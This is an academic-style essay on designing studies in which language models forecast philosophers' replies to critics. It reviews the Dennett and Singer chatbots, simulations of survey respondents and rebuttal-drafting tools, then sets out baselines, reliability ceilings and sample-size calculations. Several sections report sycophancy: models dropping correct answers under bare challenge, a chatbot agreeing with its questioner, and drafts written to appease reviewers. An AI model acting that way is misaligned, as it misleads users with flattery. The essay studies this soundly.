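Whether others can check a study depends partly on what the researchers may legally share. American copyright has expired on works published up to the end of 1930, the cutoff Levine and colleagues used for talkie's training data. Those works include Moore's *Principia Ethica* and *Ethics*, but not the 1942 volume. American books of that period lost protection if nobody renewed the copyright after 28 years, so the renewal records for each one are worth checking. Other countries have different rules.

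Courts have not settled how copyright law applies to language models. According to Ahmed and colleagues, two early American judgments held that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, within limits, while a German court found that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy. The German ruling was under appeal when they wrote. These cases concern developers, but they also matter to anyone who wants to fine-tune a model on a living philosopher's books and release the weights.

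A team can avoid most of the difficulty by publishing page references, stance codes, reply points in its own words, forecasts and scores, but not the essays and replies. Anyone with the book can then rebuild the pairs. Publishing even this much on the open web could contaminate later models, since a list of reply points is what a predictor needs. A sensible team would give the points only to researchers who ask, and keep some pairs back entirely. It should also check that any company whose model it uses won't train on the replies it submits.

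Scholars don't need permission to study printed exchanges, because they are public. For unpublished essays and private questionnaires, critics and thinkers should agree in writing to how the team will use them. The agreement should say whether they can withdraw after seeing the results. If a thinker can withdraw because a model correctly predicted an embarrassing concession, the published scores will be too low.

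## What models of individual thinkers have got right and wrong

Researchers have asked language models to answer questions as one philosopher, to fill in surveys as hundreds of philosophers, and to draft authors' replies to reviewers. Each task resembles part of predicting Moore's reply to Stevenson, so the models' mistakes suggest which ones a predictor is likely to make.

### The Dennett experiment

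An early attempt to model one philosopher used GPT-3, a language model that now looks very weak. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned it on 15 books and 269 articles by the American philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett, who gave them the texts. They wrote ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, free will and God. Dennett answered each question in 40 to 122 words, and they collected four answers to each from the model. They dropped answers that were too short, one that described Dennett in the third person and one that might have caused offence, but they did not select answers for quality.

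Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work tried to tell his answer from four generated by the model. They succeeded 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the team had expected at least 80%. Readers of a philosophy blog did about as well as the experts, at 48%. Ordinary participants, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, got 24%, which was not clearly better than chance.

These figures show how often the model's text could pass for Dennett's, which is different from predicting what he would say. The model had four chances on each question to produce an answer that experts would mistake for his, while a predictor must make a single forecast. The experts also rated every answer from 1 ("not at all like what Dennett might say") to 5 ("exactly like"). Dennett's own answers averaged 3.73 and the model's 2.34, so a typical machine answer seemed to them only a little like him.

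A machine answer can pass for Dennett's and still be wrong as a prediction of what he wrote. Dennett was asked whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. He answered that today's smart machines have no beliefs, because they cannot act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only five experts picked this as his answer, while eleven picked a machine answer that contradicted his main point by saying that some existing robots have beliefs and desires.

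The experts had a reason for their choice, because some of Dennett's early work seemed to attribute beliefs to machines quite freely. He later told the team that he wished he had added a sentence to his answer, since he did regard chess computers as very limited agents with beliefs about the pieces and the rules. The model's answer was therefore closer to his fuller view than to what he wrote. A study of printed replies would still have to mark it wrong, though a study of considered views might give it some credit, only because the team could ask Dennett.

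On free will, eleven experts chose a machine answer that began by distinguishing several kinds of freedom, such as not being physically constrained. Compatibilists, who think we can be free even if physical causes determine everything we do, commonly draw such distinctions. Dennett was a prominent compatibilist, but he argued differently here. He told the questioners that they were already showing that they had free will by asking for reasons and considering whether those reasons were persuasive. Eight experts chose his answer.

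Only readers of Dennett could see what was wrong with the model's worst answers. One answer expressed doubt that chimpanzees can suffer and compared treating an animal well to treating a stone well. Experts gave it an average of 1.20, while ordinary participants, who were rating how much it sounded like any real philosopher, gave it 2.18. The ordinary participants gave 3.59 to an answer about consciousness that the experts also rated 1.20. People who judge forecasts of a thinker's replies therefore need to know that thinker's work, because an answer can be passable philosophy and still be nothing like what the thinker would say.

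### Later imitations sound right more often than they are right

Newer models are better at passing for particular people. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) took questions from thirty episodes of *Question Time*, a BBC debate programme, and had ChatGPT answer them as the politicians, journalists and others who had appeared. A representative sample of 948 people in Britain rated the real and imitation answers. When they saw one answer at a time, they rated the imitations as more authentic, by 0.66 standard deviations. When they saw both together, the gap shrank to 0.22.

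Yet the raters judged about half of the imitations to differ in content from the real answers, and only about a third to be similar. An imitation's similarity to the real answer was almost unrelated to how authentic it seemed (a correlation of −0.16). The raters did notice when an answer was wildly out of character, and gave real answers lower authenticity ratings when the researchers attributed them to some other public figure at random. But when an answer was something a politician might plausibly say, the raters could not tell whether that politician had said it.

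The real speakers were also at a disadvantage because they had to improvise on television. They said "I think" much more than ChatGPT did and stuck less closely to the question. A thinker writing for a replies volume has months to prepare, so an imitation might not look better than the original. But in the chat test by Wang and colleagues, where the real messages were written, the best model's imitations still fooled people more often than not. Asking readers whether a forecast "sounds like Moore" would therefore reveal little about whether Moore said it.

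### Peter Singer and his chatbot

The philosopher Peter Singer could check the answers given by a chatbot modelled on him. Singer is a utilitarian, who judges actions by their effects on happiness and suffering, and is best known for his work on animals and global poverty. Sankalpa Ghose built the chatbot with Singer's help. It draws on a library of Singer's writings and interviews and follows instructions about how to behave. Matti Häyry, a philosopher at Aalto University in Finland who has known Singer for decades, interviewed the chatbot on 1 December 2024. *Sentience and Beyond* (Ghose, Häyry and Singer, 2025), published the following month, contains the transcript and Singer's comments.

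Häyry began with *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long that meets some of the criteria scientists use for sentience. He asked whether precaution required researchers to stop using it or to accept strict ethical scrutiny. The chatbot answered that scrutiny would be prudent if the worm might be sentient, citing the precautionary principle. Häyry replied that this principle puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue the experiments. The chatbot agreed, and said researchers should show that their work causes no unnecessary harm. Over the next few answers, it returned to weighing benefits against harms.

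Later Häyry remarked that he is not allowed to expose other people to disgusting smells, while scientists expose roundworms to odours the worms avoid. The chatbot said that he had raised a key ethical issue, and did not dispute his claim about people. When he described himself as a negative utilitarian, someone who cares about reducing suffering but not about adding happiness, the chatbot called his view thoughtful and mentioned that traditional utilitarians would weigh other things too.

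Singer thought that the chatbot had got nothing badly wrong, but he would have answered some points differently. He was puzzled that it had brought up the precautionary principle, which he thought utilitarians should treat only as a reminder that people give too little weight to small risks of disaster, not as an independent principle. He would have said more clearly that an animal with a few hundred neurons is unlikely to feel pain, though he admitted that nobody can be certain. He would have allowed an experiment that exposed people to bad smells if they could easily move away and the research was promising. He would also have objected that negative utilitarianism forbids giving one person a pinprick even to make billions of people much happier.

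The transcript shows that Häyry's opening question mentioned precaution and that the chatbot endorsed it in its first answer. In *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?*, Häyry recalls instead that the chatbot first defended the research on utilitarian grounds and gradually moved towards precaution as he gently pressed it. His pressure did win some further agreement, but the wording of his question may have mattered more, and the wording of a predictor's prompts could influence its answers in the same way.

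Singer and Häyry agreed that the chatbot was less willing than Singer to state a firm opinion or argue back. Ghose had intended this. He had instructed it to give "excellent, friendly and efficient replies at all times", and he worried that users could provoke a more combative version into saying things Singer would not say. A writer for the Inter-American Development Bank asked Singer and the chatbot the same questions about AI in education and found their answers strikingly similar. Even then, Singer thought the chatbot might be "a bit more cautious" than he was.

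The philosopher Nigel Warburton, writing in *The New European*, thought the chatbot more hectoring than the real Singer, because it kept steering him towards veganism. It could be both hectoring and meek, since a chatbot can promote its subject's best-known cause and still avoid telling a critic that he is wrong. A study of replies to critics would test how the chatbot responds to criticism, which is what it did worst.

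### Whether the books or the living author have the last word

The episode led Häyry to a more interesting question about who has the last word if Singer's published work does point towards more precaution than Singer will now accept. The chatbot only approximates Singer's ideas, which is a reason to defer to him, but Häyry noted that Singer is also interpreting his earlier views. The people who run such chatbots could keep editing them to match the philosopher's latest convictions, or they could treat his accumulated writings as evidence against him.

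Singer (2025), in *Am I standing in the way of my own philosophy?*, answered that philosophers sometimes do, and suggested that Hegel may have done so, perhaps because the Prussian state paid his salary. Ghose, in *Is that what I think like?*, compared the chatbot to a portrait, which shows its subject from an angle the painter chose. He had chosen to show a welcoming public persona. He asked whether the more confrontational man Häyry knew in private was the same person as the public philosopher, but did not say who should have the last word.

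The living author decides whether a forecast of a printed reply is right, because the target is whatever the author writes. Häyry has a point about forecasts of the considered view, since authors can misread their own books, as Moore did when he misdescribed his own use of "good". But this chatbot's answers are poor evidence of what Singer's books imply, because they also reflected an instruction to be friendly and a questioner who brought up precaution himself.

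Researchers could separate these influences by removing the instruction and running the interview many times, with the questioner arguing for precaution in half of the runs and against it in the rest. If the model's conclusion changes with the questioner's position, it is not evidence about the books. If the model favours precaution in both halves and can cite passages that support it, Singer would have an objection to answer.

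Ghose refined the chatbot using Singer's comments on whether he would say such things and how he would put them. Singer told him, for example, that the prose should be more direct and that he never uses the word "delves". Once an author has corrected a model's answers, its later success on the same topics no longer shows that it could have predicted the author's answers from his books.

### Simulating hundreds of philosophers

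Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested whether models preserve the differences between philosophers. They collected the profiles of 277 professional philosophers, including their specialisms and where and when they took their doctorates, along with their recorded views on up to 100 philosophical questions. Seven models, one of them a fine-tuned copy of another, answered the questions as each philosopher. On a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), the real philosophers' answers to a question had an average variance of 0.062. The models' average variance ranged from 0.026 for GPT-5.1 to 0.043 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the real philosophers' variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times as large. On ten questions, Claude gave the same answer for every philosopher it simulated.

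Some of this narrowing is what a good forecaster would produce. If Y is a philosopher's view and X is the profile, then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The left-hand side is how much philosophers' views differ overall. The first term on the right is how much the average view differs between profiles, and the second is how much philosophers with the same profile differ among themselves. A forecaster who knows only the profiles, and predicts the average view for each one, reproduces only the first term. The forecasts will therefore vary less than the philosophers' actual views, even if no better forecast is possible.

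Shi and Haupt found that the models stereotyped philosophers by exaggerating the link between what they study and what they believe. In a survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason. The gap averaged 69 points in the models' answers. Part of the exaggeration may come from the settings, which made each model always give its most likely answer. If 60% of specialists and 40% of other philosophers held a view, such a model would assign it to every specialist and nobody else.

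That explanation does not work for philosophers of biology. Four models predicted that they would be more likely than others to think that a person's survival over time is a biological matter, by 43 points on average. The large survey found no significant link. The smaller sample showed a gap of 11 points, but it included fewer than five specialists, too few to settle the question. The models' predictions seem to have been based on the word "biology".

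The models in this study were given nothing the philosophers had written, so a predictor given Moore's books may do better. Shi and Haupt cite interview-based simulations of 1,052 people as a success. A few known opinions may not be enough, though. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025), models scored 52.0 on philosophical questions when given no information about the person and 58.2 when given some of the person's other stances. Demographic facts alone raised the score to 58.4, and both together raised it to 59.7.

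The results look better when researchers compare group averages. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model, imitate 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science. The participants had rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with thirty statements, such as "Electrons exist". The model's average ratings differed from the real averages by only 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. It could not have memorised the survey, which came out after the model's release. For the physicists, it was given only a few facts about their careers.

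The imitations were again too similar to one another. The standard deviation of the real answers exceeded that of the imitations by 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers. People's ratings often spread across the whole scale or piled up at one end, while the model's clustered around the middle of their range. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera acknowledge that the match to individuals can be limited. If one philosopher rated a statement 10 and another rated it 90, a model that gave both of them 50 would match the group average exactly but miss each philosopher's rating by 40 points.

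The imitated people were also more consistent than the real ones. On a coherence scale from 0 to 50, imitated physicists scored 7.7 points higher than real physicists, and imitated philosophers scored 5.0 points higher than real philosophers. This could matter a good deal in a study of replies. Einstein told Margenau that a physicist has to waver between rationalism and empiricism, and Moore said that he was inclined both ways about ethics. A model that makes people's opinions too consistent would probably have predicted that both would choose a side.

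### Machine-written replies to reviewers

Systems that draft replies to peer reviewers come closer to the proposed task, because they start from a real criticism. *Defend* compared several ways of doing this on 185 passages from 13 reviews of four papers. One measure, "strength of refutation", compares how firmly the draft and the authors' real reply reject a criticism. The model scored 0.12 when it read the paper and the whole review and replied in one go, and 0.29 when it replied to one passage at a time.

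A little guidance on whether the reviewer's comment was flawed, what kind of mistake it made, and what kind of response to give then raised the score to 0.76. Factual correctness also rose to 0.74, from 0.45 for replies written in one go. In the finished tool, authors supply this guidance by accepting or correcting the model's suggestions. Six researchers who tried the tool rated it 3.92 out of 5 for refuting mistaken criticism.

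In the experiment, however, the guidance came from labels based on the authors' real replies. Telling a model to reject a criticism gives away most of the answer to whether the authors rejected it. When the model chose the labels itself, its score fell back to 0.29, which fits its poor record at predicting the type of response. So the model could write arguments for a given stance but was bad at predicting which stance the authors would take. With four papers and an old model, this is only a hint that predicting when Moore concedes may be harder than predicting how he argues once he has decided.

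*Paper2Rebuttal* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improved machine replies without any help from authors. The system splits a review into separate concerns, gathers evidence from the reviewed paper and related work, and plans the reply before writing it. On a scale from 0 to 5, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from 3.48 to 4.05 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 3.85 to 4.23. The replies improved most in how specific they were.

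Gemini 3 Flash gave all these scores, including those for its own drafts, and judged quality without comparing the drafts with the authors' actual replies. A reply that deals fully with every concern does well on such a test, but it would be a terrible forecast of one of Russell's brief replies. Ma and colleagues also report that when they removed the step that checks the plan, the drafts covered slightly more of the reviewers' points, but with generic explanations meant to appease the reviewer, which would make any forecast worse. Models that wrote replies directly also tended to promise too much.

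Authors under review have good reasons to be accommodating, since they want the paper accepted and can often run another experiment. Moore didn't need to satisfy an editor to get his reply accepted. A model that has learned to answer critics largely from peer review may make him sound too deferential.

### Giving way when someone objects

Models also give way in conversation, even to people who offer no argument. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked four small models multiple-choice questions and answered each reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B had room for a long response, it abandoned 13.6% of its right answers. But it also corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, so the challenge did more good than harm. The change in accuracy is

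Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

where a is the accuracy before the challenge, c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects, and k is the share of right answers that it abandons. Qwen3-4B started at 66%, which gives 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or a gain of about 5.7 points. When Lee cut its responses off at 96 tokens, it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and the gain disappeared. A predictor should therefore have room to reason before it commits itself to a forecast.

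Another model, OLMo-2 7B, often worded its replies as concessions but kept its answer. It opened 80% of its long replies with an apology or a phrase such as "You're right", but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers. A coder who read only the opening phrase would count far too many concessions, as would one who took Einstein's "entirely correct" at face value.

Making a model more stubborn can also make it correct fewer of its mistakes. When Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity to stop it from giving in when challenged, it no longer abandoned any right answers, but it corrected only 1.5% of its wrong ones, down from 13.8%. In that test, the model answered without reasoning first. An instruction not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect. These results come from small models answering questions that have a correct answer, and a model predicting Moore's reply is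 not being asked for its own opinion. Still, Stevenson's essay is a much more persuasive challenge than "Are you sure?", and a model may be swayed by it and predict that Moore would concede.

### Errors to expect in forecasts of replies

The errors described here are inferences from these studies, and a study of real replies might not find them.

*Too much concession* is the most likely error, given the Singer chatbot and the appeasing drafts. The model would assign too much probability to the stance codes for partial and full concession. Suppose, with invented figures, that thinkers concede something in 20 of 100 replies, but the model gives concession an average probability of 45%. Researchers should then compare its average for the replies that did concede with its average for the rest. If the averages are 65% and 40%, the model can partly distinguish the two groups, and researchers can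 lower all its probabilities, using a different set of exchanges to decide by how much. If both averages are 45%, the model hasn't learned what leads a thinker to concede, and lowering its probabilities won't help.

In the predicted reply points, the same error would produce vague admissions, such as "Moore will grant that the critic raises an important concern". These should match few real points once judges require a specific claim. If researchers ask the model to write a full reply, coders should ask the same questions about it as they ask about a real one, because the model's reply may open with an apology and then reject the objection.

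A model that relies on *the stereotype of a school* would predict what any philosopher of Moore's kind would say. Its stance forecasts would hardly differ between members of the school, and it would be most wrong when one of them departed from the school's view, as Moore did in his reply to Stevenson. Its reply points would be the school's stock arguments, like the compatibilist answer that experts on Dennett mistook for his. Recall might look respectable on points the thinker had made before and drop sharply on new ones. Replacing Moore's books with Russell's is too easy a test here. A more revealing test would use the books of W. D. Ross, who agreed with Moore that goodness is not a natural property but disagreed with him about duty. If the forecast stays the same with Ross's books, the model is predicting the school's view rather than Moore's.

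*Good style with the wrong argument* may not affect the stance codes at all, since a model can correctly predict that a thinker will reject a criticism and then invent the reasons. Readers would say such a forecast sounds just like Moore, but judges comparing it with his reply would find few matching points. Researchers can measure this gap by having one group judge the style and another compare the arguments.

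Some of these errors can cancel out in the total number of concessions. A model biased toward agreement predicts too many concessions, while a model that relies on a school's doctrine predicts that its members will always defend that doctrine. Suppose a thinker concedes 5 of 50 objections to central claims and 15 of 50 objections to minor ones. A model that predicts no concessions on the central claims and 20 on the minor ones gets the total exactly right, but it misses all 5 concessions that would show what could change the thinker's mind about something important. Researchers should therefore report the two kinds of objection separately.

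## Comparison forecasts, sample size and a complete study plan

A model that predicts the right stance code for 60% of objections may have learned a great deal about a thinker, or only that thinkers usually reject objections. To find out which, researchers need to compare its forecasts with others of the same replies, made with less information or by people who know the subject. They also need an estimate of the highest accuracy anyone could achieve.

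### What each comparison isolates

The table gives invented results for 240 objection-reply pairs. It uses accuracy to keep the arithmetic simple, though a real study should compare Brier scores.

| Forecast | Accuracy | What it would mean if the full model did better |
|---|---|---|
| Most common stance code in other exchanges | 50% | It learned something from this exchange |
| Model with the objection, thinker's name removed | 53% | It knows something about this thinker |
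| Model with the objection and the name, but no books | 55% | The books add to what it learned in training |
| Model with books by another member of the same school | 56% | The thinker's own books matter, and not just the school's views |
| The critic | 57% | It foresaw answers that an informed opponent didn't |
| Model with the thinker's own books | 60% | (this is the full model) |
| Specialists on the thinker | 62% | It would have beaten people who know the work well |

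The full model beats the base rate by ten points, but only four of those points depend on having the right thinker's books.

Survey researchers have already run several of these comparisons on ordinary people. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer surveys as that person. In a revision of November 2026, which used Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched 69.4% of people's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes and circumstances. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question would match 59.3%, so the result is less impressive than a comparison with random guessing, which would match 35%, suggests.

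The participants also played five games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' average error was between 0.27 and 0.29, about the same as the base rate's error of 0.28, which came from predicting the average choice for everybody. Comparing the simulations only with random guessing, which had an error of 0.39, would have hidden this failure.

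Researchers should calculate the base rate from other thinkers' exchanges, because using the pairs in the test would reveal part of the answer. They should also try a stronger version, a simple statistical rule based on facts such as the length of the whole reply, its layout, and whether the objection attacks a central claim. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, a standard statistical program trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 72.6%, nearly matching the 72.8% that Opus 5.5 scored with both the interview and the person's other survey answers.

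*Removing the thinker's writings* shows what the books contribute. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with models that imitated people who had answered more than 500 questions about themselves. The models were tested on 164 outcomes from 19 new studies, using a scale on which 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.629. A model with no information about the person scored 0.734. Adding fourteen demographic facts raised the score to 0.746. The full record raised it to 0.748, but that further gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

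In the revision by Park and colleagues, personal information helped much more. The model matched 60.4% of answers when it had a few demographic facts, 12.4 points fewer than when it had the interview and survey answers. The newer model may explain some of the difference. The tasks also differed. Park's team predicted some survey answers from others in the same survey, while Peng's team used new studies on subjects such as luxury goods and hiring algorithms. Predicting Moore's reply to an objection is probably more like Park's task when he had defended the doctrine for decades. His books may help less with an objection that had never occurred to him, which is more like Peng's task.

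A model that isn't given Moore's books can still use a lot of information about him from its training, so the table has two versions of the comparison, one with his name and one without. Even without his name, an objection that mentions Brutus or quotes *Ethics* may identify him, so researchers should ask the model to guess the thinker and report how often it succeeds.

Another useful check is how often the forecast was right on the pairs where the books changed it. When the model given interviews and survey answers departed from the answer it would have given for anybody, it matched the real person 67% of the time, while the generic answer was right in at most 25% of those cases. If Moore's books change many forecasts but make them wrong as often as right, they are adding noise.

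*Swapping in another thinker's books* replaces a check that only surveys allow. Everyone in a survey answers the same questions, so Peng and colleagues could test whether the model predicted higher answers for the people who gave them. The correlation averaged only 0.20. They point out that Park's team reported much higher correlations but calculated them across questions for each person, so a model could score well partly by predicting which questions get high answers from everyone. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports the two kinds of correlation separately. A replies study can calculate only the kind that Park's team used, because each thinker faces different objections. A model could do well on it just from the general pattern that every philosopher concedes points about wording more readily than points about doctrine.

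With another philosopher's books, the model still has this general knowledge but lacks the evidence about Moore. The other philosopher should come from the same school as Moore, since Shi and Haupt found that models overstate how alike specialists in a field are. Suppose the two sets of books lead to different forecasts on 60 of the 240 pairs. The forecast based on Moore's books is right on 28 of these, the forecast based on the other philosopher's books is right on 18, and neither is right on 14. The net gain is ten pairs, or about four percentage points, and it depends entirely on the 46 pairs where only one forecast is right.

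*The critic's forecast* shows how much of the reply an informed opponent expected. Critics sometimes publish the answer they expect, but these guesses are a poor sample, because critics have more reason to mention a defence they can rebut than one they can't. In a new symposium, researchers can ask each critic to privately fill in the same form as the model before the thinker replies. If the model succeeds only on the pairs where the critic does, it may be relying on hints in the critic's essay.

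*Specialists on the thinker* are the hardest comparison to arrange. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in another field in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They asked 25 language technology researchers to predict which of two research ideas had worked better in experiments, with five people assigned to each topic. On 45 pairs of ideas, the experts' majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for a fine-tuned model that could search earlier papers.

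That gap is only seven pairs, 29 against 22, so its true size is very uncertain. The team also reported 60.0% for the best expert on each topic, but it chose those experts by their results on the same pairs, so some of that score reflects luck rather than skill. A replies study can avoid this by using half of the pairs to choose the best specialist and reporting that person's score on the other half.

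Wen and colleagues dropped three of their 225 expert answers because the expert had read about both ideas before. The same rule would exclude almost every specialist on Moore, since nearly all of them have read his reply to Stevenson. The comparison therefore works only with new exchanges. The specialists should receive the same essays and books as the model, and enough time to use them. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study spent about nine minutes on each pair of ideas, which is too short for someone who has to read a critic's whole essay.

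### How consistent the thinker is

Even a perfect student of Moore would sometimes be wrong if Moore himself might have answered differently on another day. Park and colleagues measured this kind of inconsistency by giving their participants the same surveys again two weeks later. In the original analysis, people repeated 81.25% of their own answers and the model matched 68.85%. The team divided one by the other:

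normalised accuracy = model's accuracy / person's agreement with themselves

The result was 0.85. In a replies study, if a model correctly predicts 60% of a thinker's stance codes and the thinker gives the same kind of answer to a repeated objection 80% of the time, the result would be 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

Later work has supported the method but made Park and colleagues' 85% look less impressive. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the data that Peng and colleagues used, repeated some of its experiments in a fourth round to measure people's consistency. According to Peng and colleagues, its models were 72% accurate, which is 88% of the people's own consistency. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) warns that Park's 85% is also a ratio of this kind, not a rate of agreement. It adds that the result covers only questionnaires and tasks, so it doesn't show that a simulation could pass for the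 person in conversation. Peng and colleagues objected that Park's interviews might have covered some of the test questions. Park and colleagues' revision removed 27 test questions that the interviewer had asked in nearly the same words, and gives raw accuracy in the main text and the ratios in a supplement.

The ratio flatters weak forecasts because it ignores the base rate. In the revised study, people repeated 79.5% of their answers. The rule of giving everyone the most common answer therefore has a normalised accuracy of 59.3 / 79.5, or about 0.75, the same as the model in the example above. A better measure is how much of the distance between the base rate and the thinker's consistency a model covers:

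share of the gap closed = (accuracy − base rate) / (self-agreement − base rate)

For the interview-based simulations this is (69.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or 0.50. Adding people's other survey answers raises it to 0.67. For the invented model, with a base rate of 50%, it is 0.10 / 0.30, or 0.33.

Self-agreement isn't a strict upper limit either. Suppose a thinker who could answer the same objection many times, with no memory of earlier answers, would reject it with probability p and otherwise concede. Two of those answers agree with probability

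p² + (1 − p)²

If a thinker rejects each objection with probability 0.887, their answers to the same objection on two independent occasions will agree 80% of the time, but a forecaster who always predicts rejection will be right 88.7% of the time. At the other extreme, the thinker might have settled answers to 60% of objections and be evenly divided on the rest. Self-agreement and the best possible accuracy would then both be 80%. So with two possible outcomes, self-agreement of 80% puts the best possible accuracy somewhere between 80% and 89%. A model with 60% accuracy has reached between 68% and 75% of that limit.

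Thinkers sometimes answer the same objection more than once, even though replies volumes have no second round. Several critics in one volume may raise the same point, or a thinker may answer it again years later, as Quine did after his letter to Grünbaum. Two coders who haven't seen the answers should decide whether the objections are the same. They can ask whether a complete answer to one would also answer the other.

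These repeated objections will probably make thinkers look too consistent, because thinkers often have prepared answers to common objections and can look up what they said last time. Park's team found a similar bias. The model matched 68.3% of first-round answers from the 415 people who completed the interview but not the second survey, compared with 72.8% for those who came back, so the people whose consistency couldn't be measured were harder to predict.

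A long gap between the answers makes them agree less, because people change their minds. On 108 of 131 survey questions, Park's participants were more consistent over two weeks than other researchers had estimated from surveys two years apart. If Moore had answered Stevenson's objection again after returning to his old view, the two answers would have disagreed, however consistent he had been in 1942. Researchers should therefore report the time between answers.

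There won't be many repeated objections. If coders find 40 and the thinkers give the same kind of answer to 32, self-agreement is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 90%. The normalised accuracy of a model that is right 60% of the time could then range from 0.67 to 0.92, even ignoring uncertainty in the 60%. The model's own consistency can't substitute for the thinkers' self-agreement. When Park's team ran Opus 5.5 twice, it gave the same survey answer 96% of the time, while the people it was imitating repeated their own answers 80% of the time.

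### Why 240 pairs may be worth only 83

Suppose a study has 12 thinkers with 20 pairs each, 240 in all, and a model predicts half of the stance codes correctly. If the pairs were independent, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.25 / 240) ≈ 0.063

or about 6 percentage points either way. But they aren't independent. A model that misunderstands Moore's attitude to his early books will be wrong about many of his replies at once, and a model that always expects rejection will do well on every stubborn thinker. Russell's twentieth reply therefore tells researchers less than the first reply from someone new.

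Statisticians measure this with the correlation within a thinker, written ρ. It is 0 if being right about one of Moore's replies makes success on his others no more likely, and 1 if the model is right about all of them or none. At 50% accuracy, even a small value such as 0.1 implies that the model's underlying success rate varies between thinkers with a standard deviation of about 16 points, so rates of 34% for one thinker and 66% for another would be quite normal.

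With m pairs from each thinker, the design effect, which is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance, is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9

Dividing 240 by 2.9 leaves about 83 effective cases, and the margin of error grows to about 11 points. The study could not distinguish a model with 60% accuracy from one with 50%. With only 12 thinkers, the multiplier should be about 2.2 instead of 1.96, which raises the margin to 12 points.

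The true correlation could be higher than 0.1, especially if the model relies on a stereotype of a school of thought. If ρ is 0.2, the same 240 pairs provide only as much information as 50 independent pairs, and the margin of error is 14 points.

More thinkers help much more than more pairs from each. The variance of the measured accuracy, for k thinkers and an accuracy near 50%, is

variance = (0.25 / k) × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / m]

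Adding thinkers shrinks the whole expression, while adding pairs shrinks only the second term in the brackets. The table uses an assumed ρ of 0.1 and a multiplier of 1.96 throughout.

| Thinkers | Pairs per thinker | Total pairs | Effective cases | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | 240 | 83 | 10.8 points |
| 12 | 40 | 480 | 98 | 9.9 points |
| 12 | unlimited | unlimited | 120 | 8.9 points |
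| 24 | 10 | 240 | 126 | 8.7 points |
| 24 | 20 | 480 | 166 | 7.6 points |
| 48 | 5 | 240 | 171 | 7.5 points |

Testing 24 thinkers with ten pairs each gives a more precise result than testing 12 thinkers with any number of pairs. Researchers who coded every objection in the Russell volume would learn a lot about Russell, but very little about whether their model can predict thinkers in general.

New thinkers cost more, however, because coders have to learn each one's earlier work. If adding a thinker costs C hours and adding a pair costs c hours, the most efficient number of pairs per thinker is

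m = √[(C / c) × (1 − ρ) / ρ]

Suppose each thinker takes 40 hours of work and each pair takes two. Then this is √(20 × 9), or about 13. A journal symposium with three critics, each making four or five objections, supplies about that many.

### A proposed study from start to finish

What follows is a proposal. Its dates and numbers are choices, and a team could change any of them before registering its plan.

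*The sample* has two halves. The new half comes from 24 thinkers who have not yet written their replies, recruited through journals that plan book symposia with three critics. Coders draw four objections at random from each critic's essay, which gives 12 pairs per thinker and 288 in all. The old half also has 288 pairs, from 24 thinkers in published replies volumes. The team counts the later books and articles that discuss each reply, then takes each thinker's six most discussed replies and six of the least discussed. Because each thinker contributes six of each, differences between thinkers can't explain a difference between famous and obscure replies.

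The team posts the plan on a public register on 1 April 2027, with the model versions, prompts, coding rules and scoring program. One predictor should be a model whose weights the team can download and keep. The other can be the strongest commercial model available that day. If the company withdraws it before the last forecast, the team reports the results up to that point separately.

Two people should write the scoring program independently and test both versions on made-up data. This could catch mistakes like the one in Park and colleagues' original analysis, which divided one difference by the wrong quantity and made an experimental effect about 23 times too large. Correcting it lowered the correlation between simulated and real effects from 0.98 to 0.68. Their supplement also lists ten departures from their registered plan, and this study should publish a similar list.

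*Forecasts for the new half* run from April 2027 to March 2028, as critics finish their essays. The journal's editor holds each set of essays for three weeks before sending it to the thinker. During that time, two coders list the objections and agree on the wording, the team draws its 12, and the predictors give their probabilities for the stance codes and up to five reply points. The team deposits all of this in a public archive. Only the old half includes the line-up and the yes-or-no questions, because nobody can write them without the real reply.

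*The comparison forecasts* go into the archive at the same time. For each pair the team lodges:

- the base rate and the simple statistical rule, both fitted on a separate set of older exchanges
- the model without the thinker's books, with and without the thinker's name
- the model with books of similar length by another member of the same school
- the critic's forecast
- forecasts from three specialists on the thinker, averaged into one

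The specialists would need about five hours each, including reading, or 360 hours for all 72. For the old half, the team uses no specialists and includes the critic's forecast only where the essay states one. The team also runs its contamination checks on that half, and deposits the forecasts for that half before anyone scores them.

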